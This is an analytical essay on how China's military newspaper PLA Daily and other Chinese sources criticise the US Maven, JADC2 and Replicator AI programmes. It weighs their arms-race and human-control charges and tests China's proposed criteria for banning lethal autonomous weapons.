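# How China's military press criticises US military AI programmes

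## The newspaper, its website and the American programmes they write about

PLA Daily (*Jiefangjun Bao*) is the official newspaper of China's Central Military Commission, which is chaired by Xi Jinping and commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. The paper and its website, China Military Online, regularly publish articles on how the United States uses artificial intelligence in war, and some of these articles accuse it of wrongdoing. On 2 July 2026, for example, the website reported American plans for a "robotics and autonomous systems" command (*美国拟成立“机器人与自主系统作战司令部”*). The US Senate's armed services committee had recently passed a defence bill that would allow the Pentagon to set one up. In a comment beneath the report, Xie Hao warned that the move "may intensify the global AI arms race".

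The text is short, with one paragraph of news and one of expert comment. Xie works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank outside the armed forces. Much of the comment is about the American lead in unmanned technology, the poor coordination between the US services and the efficiency a single command might bring. Xie mentions an arms race only in the last sentence, and only as a possibility. The Chinese military chose to print this, which gives it some weight, but it is far from a statement of Chinese policy.

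### Who stands behind the paper

Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, describes PLA Daily as an official organ that publishes nothing without institutional authorisation, rather than an independent professional journal. Lim searched more than 145,000 of its articles, published between January 2018 and June 2026, and concludes that such texts can establish which positions the institution has repeatedly authorised and declined to revise, but not what individual officers privately believe. The same position repeated in many articles over years is good evidence of an institutional commitment, while a single article is weak evidence of anything beyond permission to print it.

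By Lim's keyword count, the paper ran 967 articles touching on AI in 2018 and 2,513 in 2025, which is plenty of material to test for repetition. Those figures cover AI articles of every kind, mostly on Chinese subjects, so they do not measure criticism of the United States.

In January 2026 the Defence Ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department. That left the Commission with two members, Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a career discipline inspector. The Commission's Political Work Department handles routine supervision of the newspaper, so Xi is unlikely to approve individual columns himself.

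The paper is written mainly for officers and soldiers, and its articles on foreign armies make most sense with those readers in mind. Li Jianping and Ji Fengzhu (2026), in *人工智能重塑现代战争指挥保障体系* ("AI reshapes the command support system of modern war"), survey Ukrainian, Russian, Israeli, American, European and Japanese systems at length, then urge their PLA readers to keep up with military AI and build a new kind of command support. Foreign analysts also read the paper.

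### From the printed page to English

An essay on artificial general intelligence shows how PLA Daily articles usually reach the web. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, of the National Defence University's College of Joint Operations, published it in the newspaper in January 2025, in a long-running column on "intelligentised" warfare (intelligentisation, 智能化, is the PLA's term for building AI into weapons, command and operations). According to the notes to an unofficial English version, *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, China Military Online posted the text, and Xinhua, Sina Military and Guangming Daily mirrored it. The link to a PDF of the complete printed issue later stopped working, so researchers may find only a copy.

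The military channel of People's Daily Online, the website of the Communist Party's main newspaper, also reprints PLA Daily articles, with the line 来源：解放军报, "source: PLA Daily". PLA Daily's *美军“常春藤集结”演习检验师级网信韧性* (2026), which the channel posted on 16 November, covers a US Army exercise to test a new command network. PLA Daily's *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026), posted on 24 October, is a piece of theory that opens with Friedrich Engels on how new technology forces changes in fighting, often against the commander's will. The source line identifies both as PLA Daily articles. Reprinting gives them more readers but does not make them People's Daily editorials, and copies of the same article on several sites still count as one article.

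China Military Online also has an English edition, which carries some of the Chinese content for foreign readers. Where the two differ, the Chinese text is the better source to quote because translators' choices can affect the meaning, as a later example from the Defence Ministry shows.

### Which articles carry authority

Analysts who study the Chinese party press rank articles by who signs them. The order below follows that convention because PLA Daily does not label its articles by rank.

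Editorials and articles by "this paper's commentator" (本报评论员) carry the most authority. They appear in the newspaper's name, without an individual byline. A staff commentator article is the best evidence in the paper of an authorised line, but it is poor evidence of technical judgement or of what the PLA is about to buy. Because these articles deal mostly with domestic party and army affairs, the lack of any mention of a given American programme means little.

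Commentaries under a collective pen name come next. One of PLA Daily's pen names, Jun Sheng (钧声), sounds like the Chinese for "voice of the army". Another, Jun Zhengping, is the name of a commentary studio, and China Military Online advertises the studio's social media account at the foot of its pages. Editors use such names for polemic, often against foreign governments. The commentaries show what the military wants the public to hear. They use language a spokesman might avoid and do not commit the government to anything.

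Officers and military academics sign the longer analyses under their own names. Li and Ji, for instance, give their affiliation as the National Defence University's Joint Operations College. Zhang Xiaojun and Li Lin give none in *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型* (2026) ("The US military uses the Maven system to drive its intelligent transformation"), which makes their standing harder to judge. These signed analyses are the most detailed articles, and they show what the military lets its specialists argue and wants its officers to know. Each is still the analysis of one or two people, so a proposal in one does not show that the military has adopted it.

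The roundups of foreign military news rank lowest, including short items with a comment attached, such as Xie's. They show what the editors noticed and which outside expert they chose to print. They should not count as independent evidence about the American systems they describe, because a claim about an American weapon in PLA Daily may well be translated from a Western news story. The same caution applies to some of the signed articles. Zhang and Li, for example, introduce their account of Maven in combat with "according to foreign media reports".

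None of these writers speaks for the Chinese government in the way a Defence Ministry spokesman does. On 11 March 2026 the spokesman Jiang Bin, asked about the US military's use of AI against Venezuela and Iran, objected to giving algorithms power over life and death and warned of technology running out of control. Tencent News's *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* reproduced the exchange in Chinese and English. His statement was on the record and meant for an international audience, and foreign governments can hold Beijing to it.

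The Global Times, a mass-market newspaper in the People's Daily group and outside the military chain of command, reported the same answer. Its report by Wu (2026) was headlined *国防部:反对用AI优势谋求绝对军事霸权*, meaning that China opposes using an advantage in AI to seek "absolute military hegemony" (霸权). In English, China Daily (2026) reported that Jiang opposed the pursuit of "absolute military dominance". That translation loses the link to a long tradition of denouncing American power as 霸权, and uses a term that the Pentagon could use itself.

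Civilian scholars make similar charges, sometimes more systematically. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao, who work at universities in Shanghai, argue in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* (2025) that the United States puts AI into its arsenal to preserve its military superiority and hegemony, and that this could set off an arms race. Their argument may resemble one in PLA Daily, but it has no military authorisation.

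### Project Maven

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to get software to find objects in imagery, when drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. It has since grown into the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir builds. Maven is a decision-support system, which means it sorts data and proposes options or targets while a person formally decides. Zhang and Li describe the sequence. Data comes in from sensors on land, at sea, in the air, in space and across the electromagnetic spectrum and computer networks. The software aligns the data in time and place, removes duplicates, corrects contradictions and produces one picture of the battlefield. Machine vision and large language models then pick out valuable targets, such as command posts, air-defence positions, missile launch sites and concentrations of armour, and rank them by threat. The system matches these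 targets to the forces best placed to strike them, taking limits on collateral damage into account. After the strike, it assesses the damage and uses the results in the next round.

Maven's early work served the campaign against Islamic State, but the prospect of a war with a much stronger opponent shaped what followed. The Wire China's *Katrina Manson on How AI is Changing the Nature of War* introduces Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven, as explaining how the rise of China's military influenced the American effort to put AI at the centre of its fighting capability.

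In March 2026, Zhang and Li report, a memorandum from the deputy defence secretary made Maven a standard, permanent programme and ordered the transition completed within the fiscal year. Writing in October, they do not mention whether the Pentagon met the 30 September deadline. By then US forces had used Maven in the strikes on Iran, and the programme was still adding tools. Li and Ji note that it now includes one from the company Dataminr that uses AI agents to analyse public sources.

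### JADC2

Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or JADC2, is harder to define because it is an aim that many programmes share. The Pentagon adopted a strategy for it in 2021 and published a summary the following year. The armed services had built their networks separately, so data on a target detected by one service might not reach another service's weapon in time. Under JADC2, any sensor should be able to send its data to a shared network. Software would combine the data and suggest responses, a commander would choose one, and the order would go to whichever ship, aircraft or battery was best placed, regardless of service. The Pentagon later added "Combined" to the front of the name to include allies, making the abbreviation CJADC2.

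Much of the groundwork was administrative. According to *Move Fast and Scale*, by Hicks and Sherman, Kathleen Hicks ordered in spring 2021, as deputy defence secretary, that the department's scattered data be made visible, accessible and interoperable. Small teams then went to the regional military headquarters to help them use the data. China and Russia are both part of the justification, because both have missiles and jammers that could cut an American force off from its headquarters. The joint warfighting concept that the defence secretary approved in 2021 was about defeating "peer adversaries", a Pentagon term that covers both countries.

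There is no completion date to report. Zhang and Li now describe Maven as one of JADC2's standard operational systems. The US Army is also working on its own network, Next Generation Command and Control, which is the subject of the PLA Daily article of November 2026. The 4th Infantry Division had been testing the system since 2025 and finished that phase with an exercise in Colorado in May.

### Replicator

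Hicks announced Replicator on 28 August 2023, at a defence industry conference in Washington. The aim was to field autonomous systems "at a scale of multiple thousands, in multiple domains" within 18 to 24 months (TWZ, 2023). The systems were to be "attritable", meaning useful in combat but cheap enough to risk losing.

Replicator was a way of buying weapons, meant to move promising prototypes into production. Hicks and Sherman describe a series of "valleys of death" between research, prototype and mass production, where good designs failed. Replicator addressed the last gap, between prototype and mass production, by using the deputy secretary's authority to push selected systems into production without waiting for the normal two-year budget cycle. Hicks wanted the machines to keep working as a dispersed group even when an enemy had jammed or cut their communications. At the launch she promised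 to follow the Pentagon's existing ethical approach to AI and autonomy, and gave few details of the weapons.

Of the three programmes, Replicator was the most openly created to counter China. Hicks said China's biggest advantage was mass, in ships, missiles and people, and promised, "We'll counter the PLA's mass with mass of our own". Looking back, she and Sherman also say the primary motive was to deter aggression as the PLA rapidly advanced. They add that the Chinese company DJI had nearly cornered the market for small drones and many of their parts, and that the Pentagon needed a supply chain that did not run through China.

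The Pentagon missed Replicator's target of fielding thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025, but a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group took over the work. In December 2025, the head of US Indo-Pacific Command told reporters that Replicator was "alive". Hicks and Sherman conclude from the public record that the initiative's core intent, approach and funding continue. A larger body may follow the group, as the defence bill that the Senate committee passed in 2026 would let the Pentagon set up a robotics and autonomous systems command. Xie commented on the proposed command in July without mentioning Replicator.

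## The charges against Maven, JADC2 and Replicator

PLA Daily's longer articles on American military technology mostly explain how the systems work and where they fail. Accusations are rarer and tend to appear in a headline or closing paragraph. The harshest one discussed here is about JADC2, from May 2020, when the programme had barely begun. Maven got a detailed and fairly admiring analysis in October 2026. The Chinese press commentary on Replicator below comes from the Global Times, so it is not evidence of the military's line, though PLA Daily may have covered the programme too.

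### An article on JADC2, step by step

On 7 May 2020 PLA Daily gave much of its foreign-armies page to "all-domain warfare" (全域战), the American way of fighting that JADC2 would support. Li Mengyuan and Zheng Dazhuang (2020), researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, wrote the main article, *美推动“全域战”应对“大国竞争”* ("The US promotes 'all-domain warfare' to deal with 'great-power competition'"). It is a signed analysis, so it has less authority than a staff commentary.

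Li and Zheng take their facts largely from American sources. They start from a US Government Accountability Office report on problems with the Air Force's new battle management system, a statement by the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a Congressional Research Service paper on JADC2. They trace the idea back to a 2012 Pentagon concept, then describe trials such as one in December 2019, in which F-22 and F-35 fighters, a destroyer, an Army rocket launcher and a ground radar shared one picture of the battlefield. They also report that American forces get 95 per cent of their reconnaissance intelligence and 90 per cent of their military communications through space systems. A PLA officer would readily see from those figures that this dependence on space systems makes such a force vulnerable.

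Li and Zheng infer that the United States is motivated by its turn from fighting terrorists to competing with great powers, and by a wish to recover the freedom of action that its opponents' sensors and precision weapons have taken away. American officials would agree with nearly all of this. Li and Zheng add the label "Cold War thinking" (冷战思维), which appears above the headline and again in the last paragraph, but they give no argument for it in between.

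The final part of Li and Zheng's article is mostly about practical obstacles, such as limited bandwidth, false data, commands organised around the separate services, and services that put their own budgets first. Their prediction comes at the very end, where they ask whether the concept has a fatal flaw and could lead to total war or nuclear war, and close with the image of Pandora's box. They don't explain how such a war would start. To make the case, they would have to explain what a nuclear-armed state might do if it thought an American network was about to destroy its missiles or headquarters. The obstacles they list also weaken the warning, because a network that the services cannot agree to build is not much of a threat yet.

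A companion piece on the same page makes the nuclear warning look even more like an afterthought. Wen Yu's *一字之差大不同* ("One character makes a big difference") describes all-domain warfare as preparation for large, high-technology *conventional* wars over the next 20 to 30 years.

Li and Zheng propose no remedy, whether a treaty, talks or a Chinese countermeasure. They also do not mention artificial intelligence. They criticise a military network and the strategy behind it, so citing the article as PLA Daily's verdict on military AI overstates its scope.

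American analysts had a practical reason to read such articles. *Chinese Views of All-Domain Operations* (Solen 2020), a paper for the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, points out that China's view of the concept's feasibility would be a major factor in whether China tried to counter it. The list of obstacles is therefore more useful for predicting China's response than the language about Pandora's box.

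### Maven in Ukraine, Venezuela and Iran

In the main PLA Daily article on Maven, published on 12 October 2026, Zhang Xiaojun and Li Lin describe the system's use in three conflicts. During the war in Ukraine, they write, American forces combined reconnaissance data at computing sites outside the country, removed the sensitive parts and passed on the locations of Russian artillery, supply hubs and command posts. In Venezuela, during Operation Absolute Resolve, Maven picked out targets in a city where military and civilian sites were mixed together, and helped to coordinate special forces, aircraft and electronic jamming from a command platform at sea. In the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, they say, it rapidly screened more than a thousand key targets and cut the time from detection to attack to minutes, then automatically assessed the damage and helped to plan second strikes.

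Zhang and Li attribute the Ukrainian account to foreign media but name no source for the claims about Venezuela and Iran, which are flattering to the Americans. Their praise for Maven's ability to make fine distinctions in a Venezuelan city fits badly with a later passage, which lists urban cover, jamming and deception among the conditions that make the system noticeably less accurate. Both statements could be true if Venezuela's forces did little to hide, but Zhang and Li do not address this.

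Zhang and Li also say that storing so much secret data in one place creates a security risk, and that in intense fighting the volume of output can overwhelm a commander and make decisions worse. This is the sort of criticism a staff college would make of any army's equipment. Zhang and Li do not accuse the United States of seeking hegemony or starting an arms race, and they raise no moral objection to the system.

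### Where the familiar charges come from

Chinese critics of American military AI make a fairly stable set of accusations, but PLA Daily's own writers make some of them only weakly, or against targets other than the United States.

In March 2026 the Defence Ministry made a version of the charge that the United States wants absolute superiority, and the Shanghai academics Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao make it in their 2025 article. The word for hegemony, 霸权, does not appear in the Maven analysis or in either of the 2020 articles on all-domain warfare. Wen comes closest to making the charge, writing that American officers grew used to absolute control of the air, the sea and computer networks during decades of fighting terrorists, and that their new concepts are meant for opponents who can deny them that control. Wen presents this as the US military's own view of its problem.

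The claim that American programmes force other countries to respond appears on China Military Online in one sentence about an arms race, at the end of Xie Hao's July 2026 comment. Academics develop it further. Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao (2024), in *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响* ("The trend towards AI in US military strategy and its effects"), argue that the American shift will push other states into similar changes and sharpen the rivalry between great powers. They also expect AI to weaken nuclear deterrence, because the technology spreads easily and its use is hard to trace. They advise China to watch closely and prepare, which is the response they say the United States is provoking.

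In the charge about miscalculation, the Chinese word 误判 can mean either a battlefield error or a strategic misjudgement, in which one government misreads another. Zhang and Li use it for software that misidentifies a target. Li and Ji, in their survey of command systems published the same day, use it for a wrong assessment of a strike's results, and warn that an algorithm's speed magnifies the consequences of the error. They want human checks and a traceable chain of responsibility. Only Xie Siqiang (2026), of the Academy of Military Sciences, writes about strategic misjudgement. In *推动智能向善，共筑安全屏障* ("Steer intelligence towards good and build a security barrier together"), published in PLA Daily on 15 September, Xie warned that biased data could magnify such misjudgement and that autonomous systems out of control could escalate a conflict. The article does not name the United States. A targeting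 error could lead one government to misread another's intentions, for example if the wrong ship were sunk in a crisis, but none of these writers sets out that chain of events. Translating 误判 as "miscalculation" throughout would therefore make them seem to agree more than they do.

PLA Daily's writers offer little support for the idea that networks such as JADC2 bind allies to American plans. Zhang and Li report that the Pentagon wants better intelligence sharing with NATO and its Five Eyes partners (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand), but they call those links fragile because allied laws restrict what data can cross borders. If anything, allies are holding the network back. Li and Ji note that NATO is running a nine-month test of Lattice, an air-command platform from the American company Anduril. Their one explicit call for vigilance concerns Japan, which has ordered an "AI staff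 officer" from Fujitsu for about 100 million yen and also plans to bring in American systems. Li and Ji describe allies buying American software, which could make them dependent on it, but they do not draw that conclusion.

Technology companies get gentler treatment still. Zhang and Li say of Palantir only that it builds Maven. The fuller accusation reached Chinese readers in October 2026 through the Global Times, in *英媒：硅谷造武器，这些科技从业者还可信吗* (2026) ("British media: Silicon Valley is making weapons, can we trust these tech people?"). This is a translation of an article by the British writer Mark Urban in the London *Times* about an American book by the journalist Sharon Weinberger, who sees a "Silicon Valley industrial complex" in which venture capital pays for weapons and puts great power in private hands. The people Urban has met in defence and intelligence worry more about the armed forces'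 growing dependence on cloud services from companies such as Amazon and Oracle. The Chinese contribution was to select and translate the article.

The Defence Ministry makes the last charge, that algorithms are gaining power over life and death. The closest passage in these PLA Daily articles is about Israel's use of the Lavender system in Gaza. Li and Ji write that Lavender scored suspected militants on their communications, social ties and movements and produced strike lists, and that the danger to civilians caused great controversy.

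### Does the arms-race charge hold?

Ding and Jiang present the fullest academic version of this charge. They consider how American AI weapons affect strategic stability between the two countries. Strategic stability combines crisis stability, where neither side gains by striking first in a crisis, with arms-race stability, where neither side's weapons push the other to build more.

A fast targeting network could damage crisis stability by making the other side more willing to strike first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government expects 30 units of harm if it starts a war, 100 if the enemy strikes first, and none if it waits and no attack comes. Striking first then looks better only if the government puts the chance of an enemy attack above 30 per cent. If the enemy acquires a network that can find and destroy missiles and headquarters much faster, and the harm from being struck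 first rises to 150, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. Faster operations also leave less time to check whether an attack is really coming.

Reasoning about first strikes can also favour the American programmes. Zhang Yifan's *五角大楼制订“复制者”计划的背后* ("Behind the Pentagon's Replicator plan"), a 2023 Global Times analysis, describes large warships and aircraft as hard to hide, hard to protect and too costly to lose. Destroying one can disable a whole combat system. An enemy gains less by striking first at thousands of cheap, scattered machines. Drones reduce the reward for striking first if they can survive an attack and still defend a coast, but increase it if they hunt for missile launchers. The Pentagon kept most of Replicator's contents secret, which gave Chinese planners good reason to assume its drones would hunt launchers.

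Some of the best evidence for the Chinese charge about arms-race stability comes from American officials. According to the South China Morning Post's *US military urged to act faster on interlinked warfare system*, US officials believe the need to counter JADC2 is driving Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, China's own concept for linking forces across domains. As the headline suggests, the Chinese effort then became a reason for the Americans to move faster. Officials who want money for JADC2 have an interest in describing China this way. Still, the account describes an arms race in the ordinary sense, in which each side cites the other's programme to justify its own.

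The American reply is that China moved first. Hicks, the deputy defence secretary, presented Replicator as an answer to the mass that the PLA already had. She argued that existing crewed weapons alone could not win a future war with China, as Klare (2023) reported in *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment*. *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, goes further and calls fully autonomous weapons necessary for the island's defence because jamming could make remote control impossible. It attributes the problem to China's military expansion and its threats to take Taiwan by force.

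This answers the accusation about motive well, but it does much less to show that Replicator will not feed an arms race. In what international relations scholars call a "security dilemma", one state arms for its own protection, its rival feels less safe and arms in turn, and neither ends up more secure. This can happen even if neither state wants hegemony. Weapons that Washington considers essential to protect Taiwan look to Beijing like preparation for a war over territory it claims.

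People outside China share this worry. A paper from the Japanese navy's staff college, Takahashi Hideyuki's *台湾海峡危機と米中軍事競争* (2025) ("The Taiwan Strait crisis and US-China military competition"), finds that Replicator would make American forces more flexible but also risks accelerating the arms race and complicating security in the region. Japan is an American ally and would be close to any fighting over Taiwan, so its officers have little reason to repeat Beijing's case. Media outside China have also used dramatic language. The Greek news site Protothema's *US military plans to thwart China with 1,000s of autonomous war drones* (2023) opened by saying that Hicks had "officially kicked off the AI drone wars".

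Replicator missed its August 2025 target, and a month later the Global Times published an article on the reasons, drawn mostly from American and British reporting. In it, Wu Yan (2025) recalls that the defence expert Bill Greenwalt had warned from the start that the Pentagon could not buy enough equipment in the time allowed. Hicks had asked for $1 billion over two years, but many members of Congress thought the plan needed billions more. One of the chosen weapons, the Switchblade drone, cost about ten times as much as the cheap drones used in Ukraine, where the two sides were sending up more than a thousand a day. Parts were also a problem, because Skydio, the largest American drone maker, could no longer get Chinese batteries after China sanctioned it over arms sales to Taiwan.

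Chen Shan (2024), also in the Global Times, reported that Ukrainian soldiers had found that Switchblade drones tended to lose contact under Russian jamming. Chen and Wu both cited critics who called the whole plan a huge gamble, because China can mass-produce drones more easily than the United States can.

These failures weaken the charge that Replicator fuelled an arms race. The drones fielded by August 2025 were too few to change the military balance much, so they can hardly have forced China to build more. Any pressure on Beijing would have come from the announcement and from what Chinese planners expected to follow. That pressure could be real, since armies plan years ahead and the Pentagon has continued the work under another name. But showing it would require evidence that Chinese decisions changed because of Replicator, and commentary in the Global Times suggests otherwise, describing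 the programme as an overpriced American attempt to compete where China is strong. There is better evidence that JADC2 provoked a Chinese response.

### Maven and the power over life and death

Maven's role in the Iran campaign is the obvious test of the charge about algorithms and killing. The best-supported claim in the public account is that American forces used the system there. Zhang and Li say so in PLA Daily, and the Russian state agency Sputnik repeated media reports that planners had used Maven, running on the AI model Claude, to choose targets. The two outlets should not count as independent confirmation, however, since Sputnik was relaying other media and Zhang and Li give no source. Zhang and Li's figure of more than a thousand targets and their claim about minutes deserve less confidence than the claim that American forces used Maven.

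If the figure of a thousand targets is roughly right, the human check could have been cursory. One officer approving a thousand targets in a day would have less than a minute and a half for each. A large staff could spend much longer on each target, and Zhang and Li do not say how many people were involved or over what period. Their account shows how a system's pace might turn formal approval into a routine, but it does not show that this happened.

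Reports about an American strike on a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, are far more serious. The strike, early in the war, killed more than a hundred people. By 24 March 2026 it was already casting doubt on the Pentagon's plans for AI targeting, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The article quoted a Ukrainian drone developer, an outsider, who thought the strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. On 19 September Bloomberg reported, citing sources who had taken part in the investigation, that the US military had used AI when it decided to attack the school. The Chinese portal China.com carried the story the next day, in *美军战争初期袭击伊朗女子学校致百余人死亡，被曝当时用了AI技术* (2026).

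Sources inside the investigation are much better placed than a commentator abroad to know what happened, but "used AI" could mean several things. Software might have marked the building as a military site, moved it up a list analysts had already drawn up, or only summarised documents for the staff. The blame would fall differently in each case. China.com's summary does not identify the system, so the report does not establish that Maven chose the school or that officers working without AI would have spared it.

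PLA Daily's two October articles on AI in command both discuss the Iran war and came out more than three weeks after Bloomberg's report. Neither mentions Minab, although it was a ready example for criticising US military AI. Zhang and Li present the speed of the strikes on Iran as proof that Maven is effective.

Another test comes from Somalia, where American forces used Maven in its early years. In an Intercept article, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) finds no evidence that the system reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. *Maven's dawn* (2026), a parallel report for the monitoring group Airwars, finds that civilian harm increased when the military began using AI. This does not prove that Maven caused the increase, because the number of strikes or the kind of target may have changed at the same time. But it counts against supporters' claim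 that the software protects civilians, and it is stronger ground for criticism than anything PLA Daily printed about Maven.

American doctrine still assigns the decision to people. In June 2026 Sputnik published an account of the Pentagon's revised rules on choosing targets, *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) ("Media: Pentagon allows AI a bigger role in future military target selection"), based on Western reporting of an internal document. According to Sputnik, humans initiate actions under the current rules, but the document describes a possible move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. It adds that the speed of future wars and opponents' success with AI may require fully autonomous systems. The second of these reasons follows the logic of an arms race. Sputnik is a weak source for an American document, and the wording has been relayed at least twice. If the account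 is accurate, the ministry's charge overstates what the rules allow today but describes fairly well where they may be heading.

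## How the charges match China's arms-control positions

China has said since 2018 that it wants an international ban on some autonomous weapons. The ban it proposes would not cover Maven, and very probably would not cover the kind of drone the Pentagon wanted from Replicator. China's broader statements about human control and military superiority apply to both, but they are not binding and include no test for whether a country has broken them.

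### What the official papers ask for

The proposal dates from April 2018, when government experts met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. China submitted a position paper with a five-part definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. A few days later, its delegation announced that it wanted to negotiate a new protocol to the convention, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of non-governmental groups, added China to its list of countries calling for a ban. Lawfare, an American website on law and security, noted that the position paper itself had not endorsed a ban. *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the delegation also stressed that it meant a ban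 only on using the weapons, which countries could still develop and build.

In December 2021 China submitted a second paper, on military AI in general. Xinhua (2021) reported that Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, called it the country's first proposal on regulating the subject. The Foreign Ministry's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) asks countries, "especially major countries", to refrain from seeking absolute military advantage and never to use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony. It says weapons must be under human control, with efforts to ensure that people can suspend them at any time. It also says people should bear final responsibility and governments should work towards a universal international regime. The paper does not name the United States, and it contains no definitions, inspections or deadlines.

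Asia Times compared the line about never starting a war to a "no first use" policy like China's for nuclear weapons. The comparison is loose because a no-first-use pledge rules out a particular act, while a government that believed it was defending itself could use any AI weapon without breaking the 2021 commitment.

The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in 2023, covers AI in general. Its military content repeats the 2021 request that countries, especially major ones, be prudent and responsible. Defence Ministry spokesman Wu Qian gave more detail when he praised the initiative. As quoted in Geopolitechs' *China's National Defense Ministry pledges to regulate military use of AI*, Wu said China opposed using an advantage in AI to harm other countries' sovereignty and territorial security, and wanted weapons always to stay under human control.

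The latest arms-control white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), is more accusatory. In it, the State Council Information Office complains that "a certain country", plainly the United States, seeks "absolute strategic superiority", expands its armaments and has placed intermediate-range missiles in the Asia-Pacific. The office accuses nobody in the passages on AI, which come much later. It asks that people control all relevant weapons and take ultimate responsibility for them, and in the chapter on new technologies it calls for the UN to play "a pivotal role" in writing the rules. It also promises that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race", and says in the same sentence that China is advancing its "military intelligence", which here almost certainly means intelligentisation rather than spying.

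### The newspaper beside the official texts

PLA Daily's writers use much of this vocabulary, especially on human control. In October 2026, Li Jianping and Ji Fengzhu called for human checks and a traceable chain of responsibility, which is close to the 2021 paper's demand for an "accountability mechanism". Xie Siqiang used the official slogan "AI for good" (智能向善) in a headline in September 2026. Xie also worried that AI could magnify strategic misjudgement and escalate a conflict, and both concerns appear in the 2021 paper.

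The newspaper is milder than the government on military superiority. Wen Yu described American officers' desire for "absolute control" as a habit left over from fighting terrorists, while the government's papers treat the pursuit of absolute advantage as a policy and object to it.

The newspaper rarely mentions the UN when it criticises American programmes. Neither Li Mengyuan and Zheng Dazhuang's 2020 article on JADC2 nor Xie Hao's comment on the proposed robotics command calls for UN rules. Li and Zheng's closing warning of nuclear war goes further than the diplomats' 2021 paper, which mentions only damage to "global strategic balance and stability". Li and Zheng cannot have been exaggerating the paper's position, because they wrote 19 months before it.

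The harshest official language came from the Defence Ministry, in Jiang Bin's answer of 11 March 2026 to the question about Venezuela and Iran. Wu Ming reported in the Global Times that Jiang opposed giving algorithms power over life and death, militarising AI without limits, using it to violate other countries' sovereignty and letting it influence decisions in war too heavily. Jiang said these practices could make the disasters in the American film *The Terminator* come true. Jiang also opposed using AI to seek "absolute military hegemony" and offered to work with other countries on rules, with the UN at the core.

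That phrase joins two ideas that the 2021 paper put in separate paragraphs, where China asked countries not to seek "absolute military advantage" and not to use AI to "pursue hegemony". The first is a request about the balance of forces, while the second is an accusation about intentions. Official American statements make the first part easy to support. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, an article from the Canadian think tank CIGI, reports that the 2025 US National Security Strategy promises American dominance in autonomous weapons. That promise shows that the United States seeks superiority, but whether this amounts to hegemony depends on what it would do with that superiority.

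### China's five criteria

In 2018 the five criteria defined a lethal autonomous weapon. In China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) they became the marks of an "unacceptable" one:

1. Lethality: the weapon carries enough payload to kill.
2. Autonomy: no human intervenes or has control "during the entire process of executing a task".
3. Impossibility of termination: once it has started, nobody can stop it.
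4. Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
5. Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

China suggests a legal ban on weapons that meet all five criteria on its list, so a weapon that fails any one of them would not be banned. China adds that the list is not complete, so a banned weapon might have to meet further conditions.

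A second category, "acceptable" weapons, may be highly autonomous but must always be under human control. The weapons must comply with the law of war, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. China wants these weapons regulated rather than banned, with each country deciding its own measures.

### Would the ban cover a Replicator drone or Maven?

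The table applies the five criteria to Maven and to a hypothetical drone of the sort Replicator was meant to produce. The drone carries a small warhead, and its battery lasts 40 minutes. A soldier launches it towards an area five kilometres across, where it searches for armoured vehicles. It can attack one even after jamming has cut its radio link. Its software does not change in flight.

| Criterion | The invented drone | Maven |
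|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Met: it has a warhead | Not met: it is software without a payload |
| Autonomy | Arguable: a soldier picks the area, but nobody controls the attack | Not met: a person formally decides |
| Impossibility of termination | Arguable: nobody can recall it while the link is down | Not met: the staff can stop using it |
| Indiscriminate killing | Not met: it looks for armoured vehicles | Not met: it selects and ranks targets |
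| Evolution | Not met: its software is fixed in flight | Doubtful: it reuses the results of strikes, but under supervision |

The drone meets at most three of the criteria, so the ban would not apply to it. Mistaking a bus for an armoured vehicle would not change this, because the drone would still be selecting targets, though badly, and the fourth criterion describes a weapon that kills regardless of target. The ban would cover the drone only if an engineer made it attack anything it found and learn abilities nobody had foreseen. Few commanders would want such a weapon near their own troops, and the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks.

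The drone does not fit the "acceptable" category either, because nobody can suspend it while the enemy is jamming. Neither of China's two categories covers the weapons governments disagree about most, which are machines that select targets with some discrimination after losing contact with their operators.

Maven is an easier case. China limits the discussion to "autonomous weapons platforms with a lethal mission payload", and Maven has no payload, so it falls outside the ban. So does whatever AI the US military reportedly used before the strike on the school in Minab. China also argues that autonomy outside the "killing chain" raises no humanitarian concern, and gives reconnaissance drones as an example. This exemption is not needed to exclude Maven, and it might not cover Maven anyway, because the same working paper counts observation as the first link in the chain, and Maven's observations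 lead to strikes.

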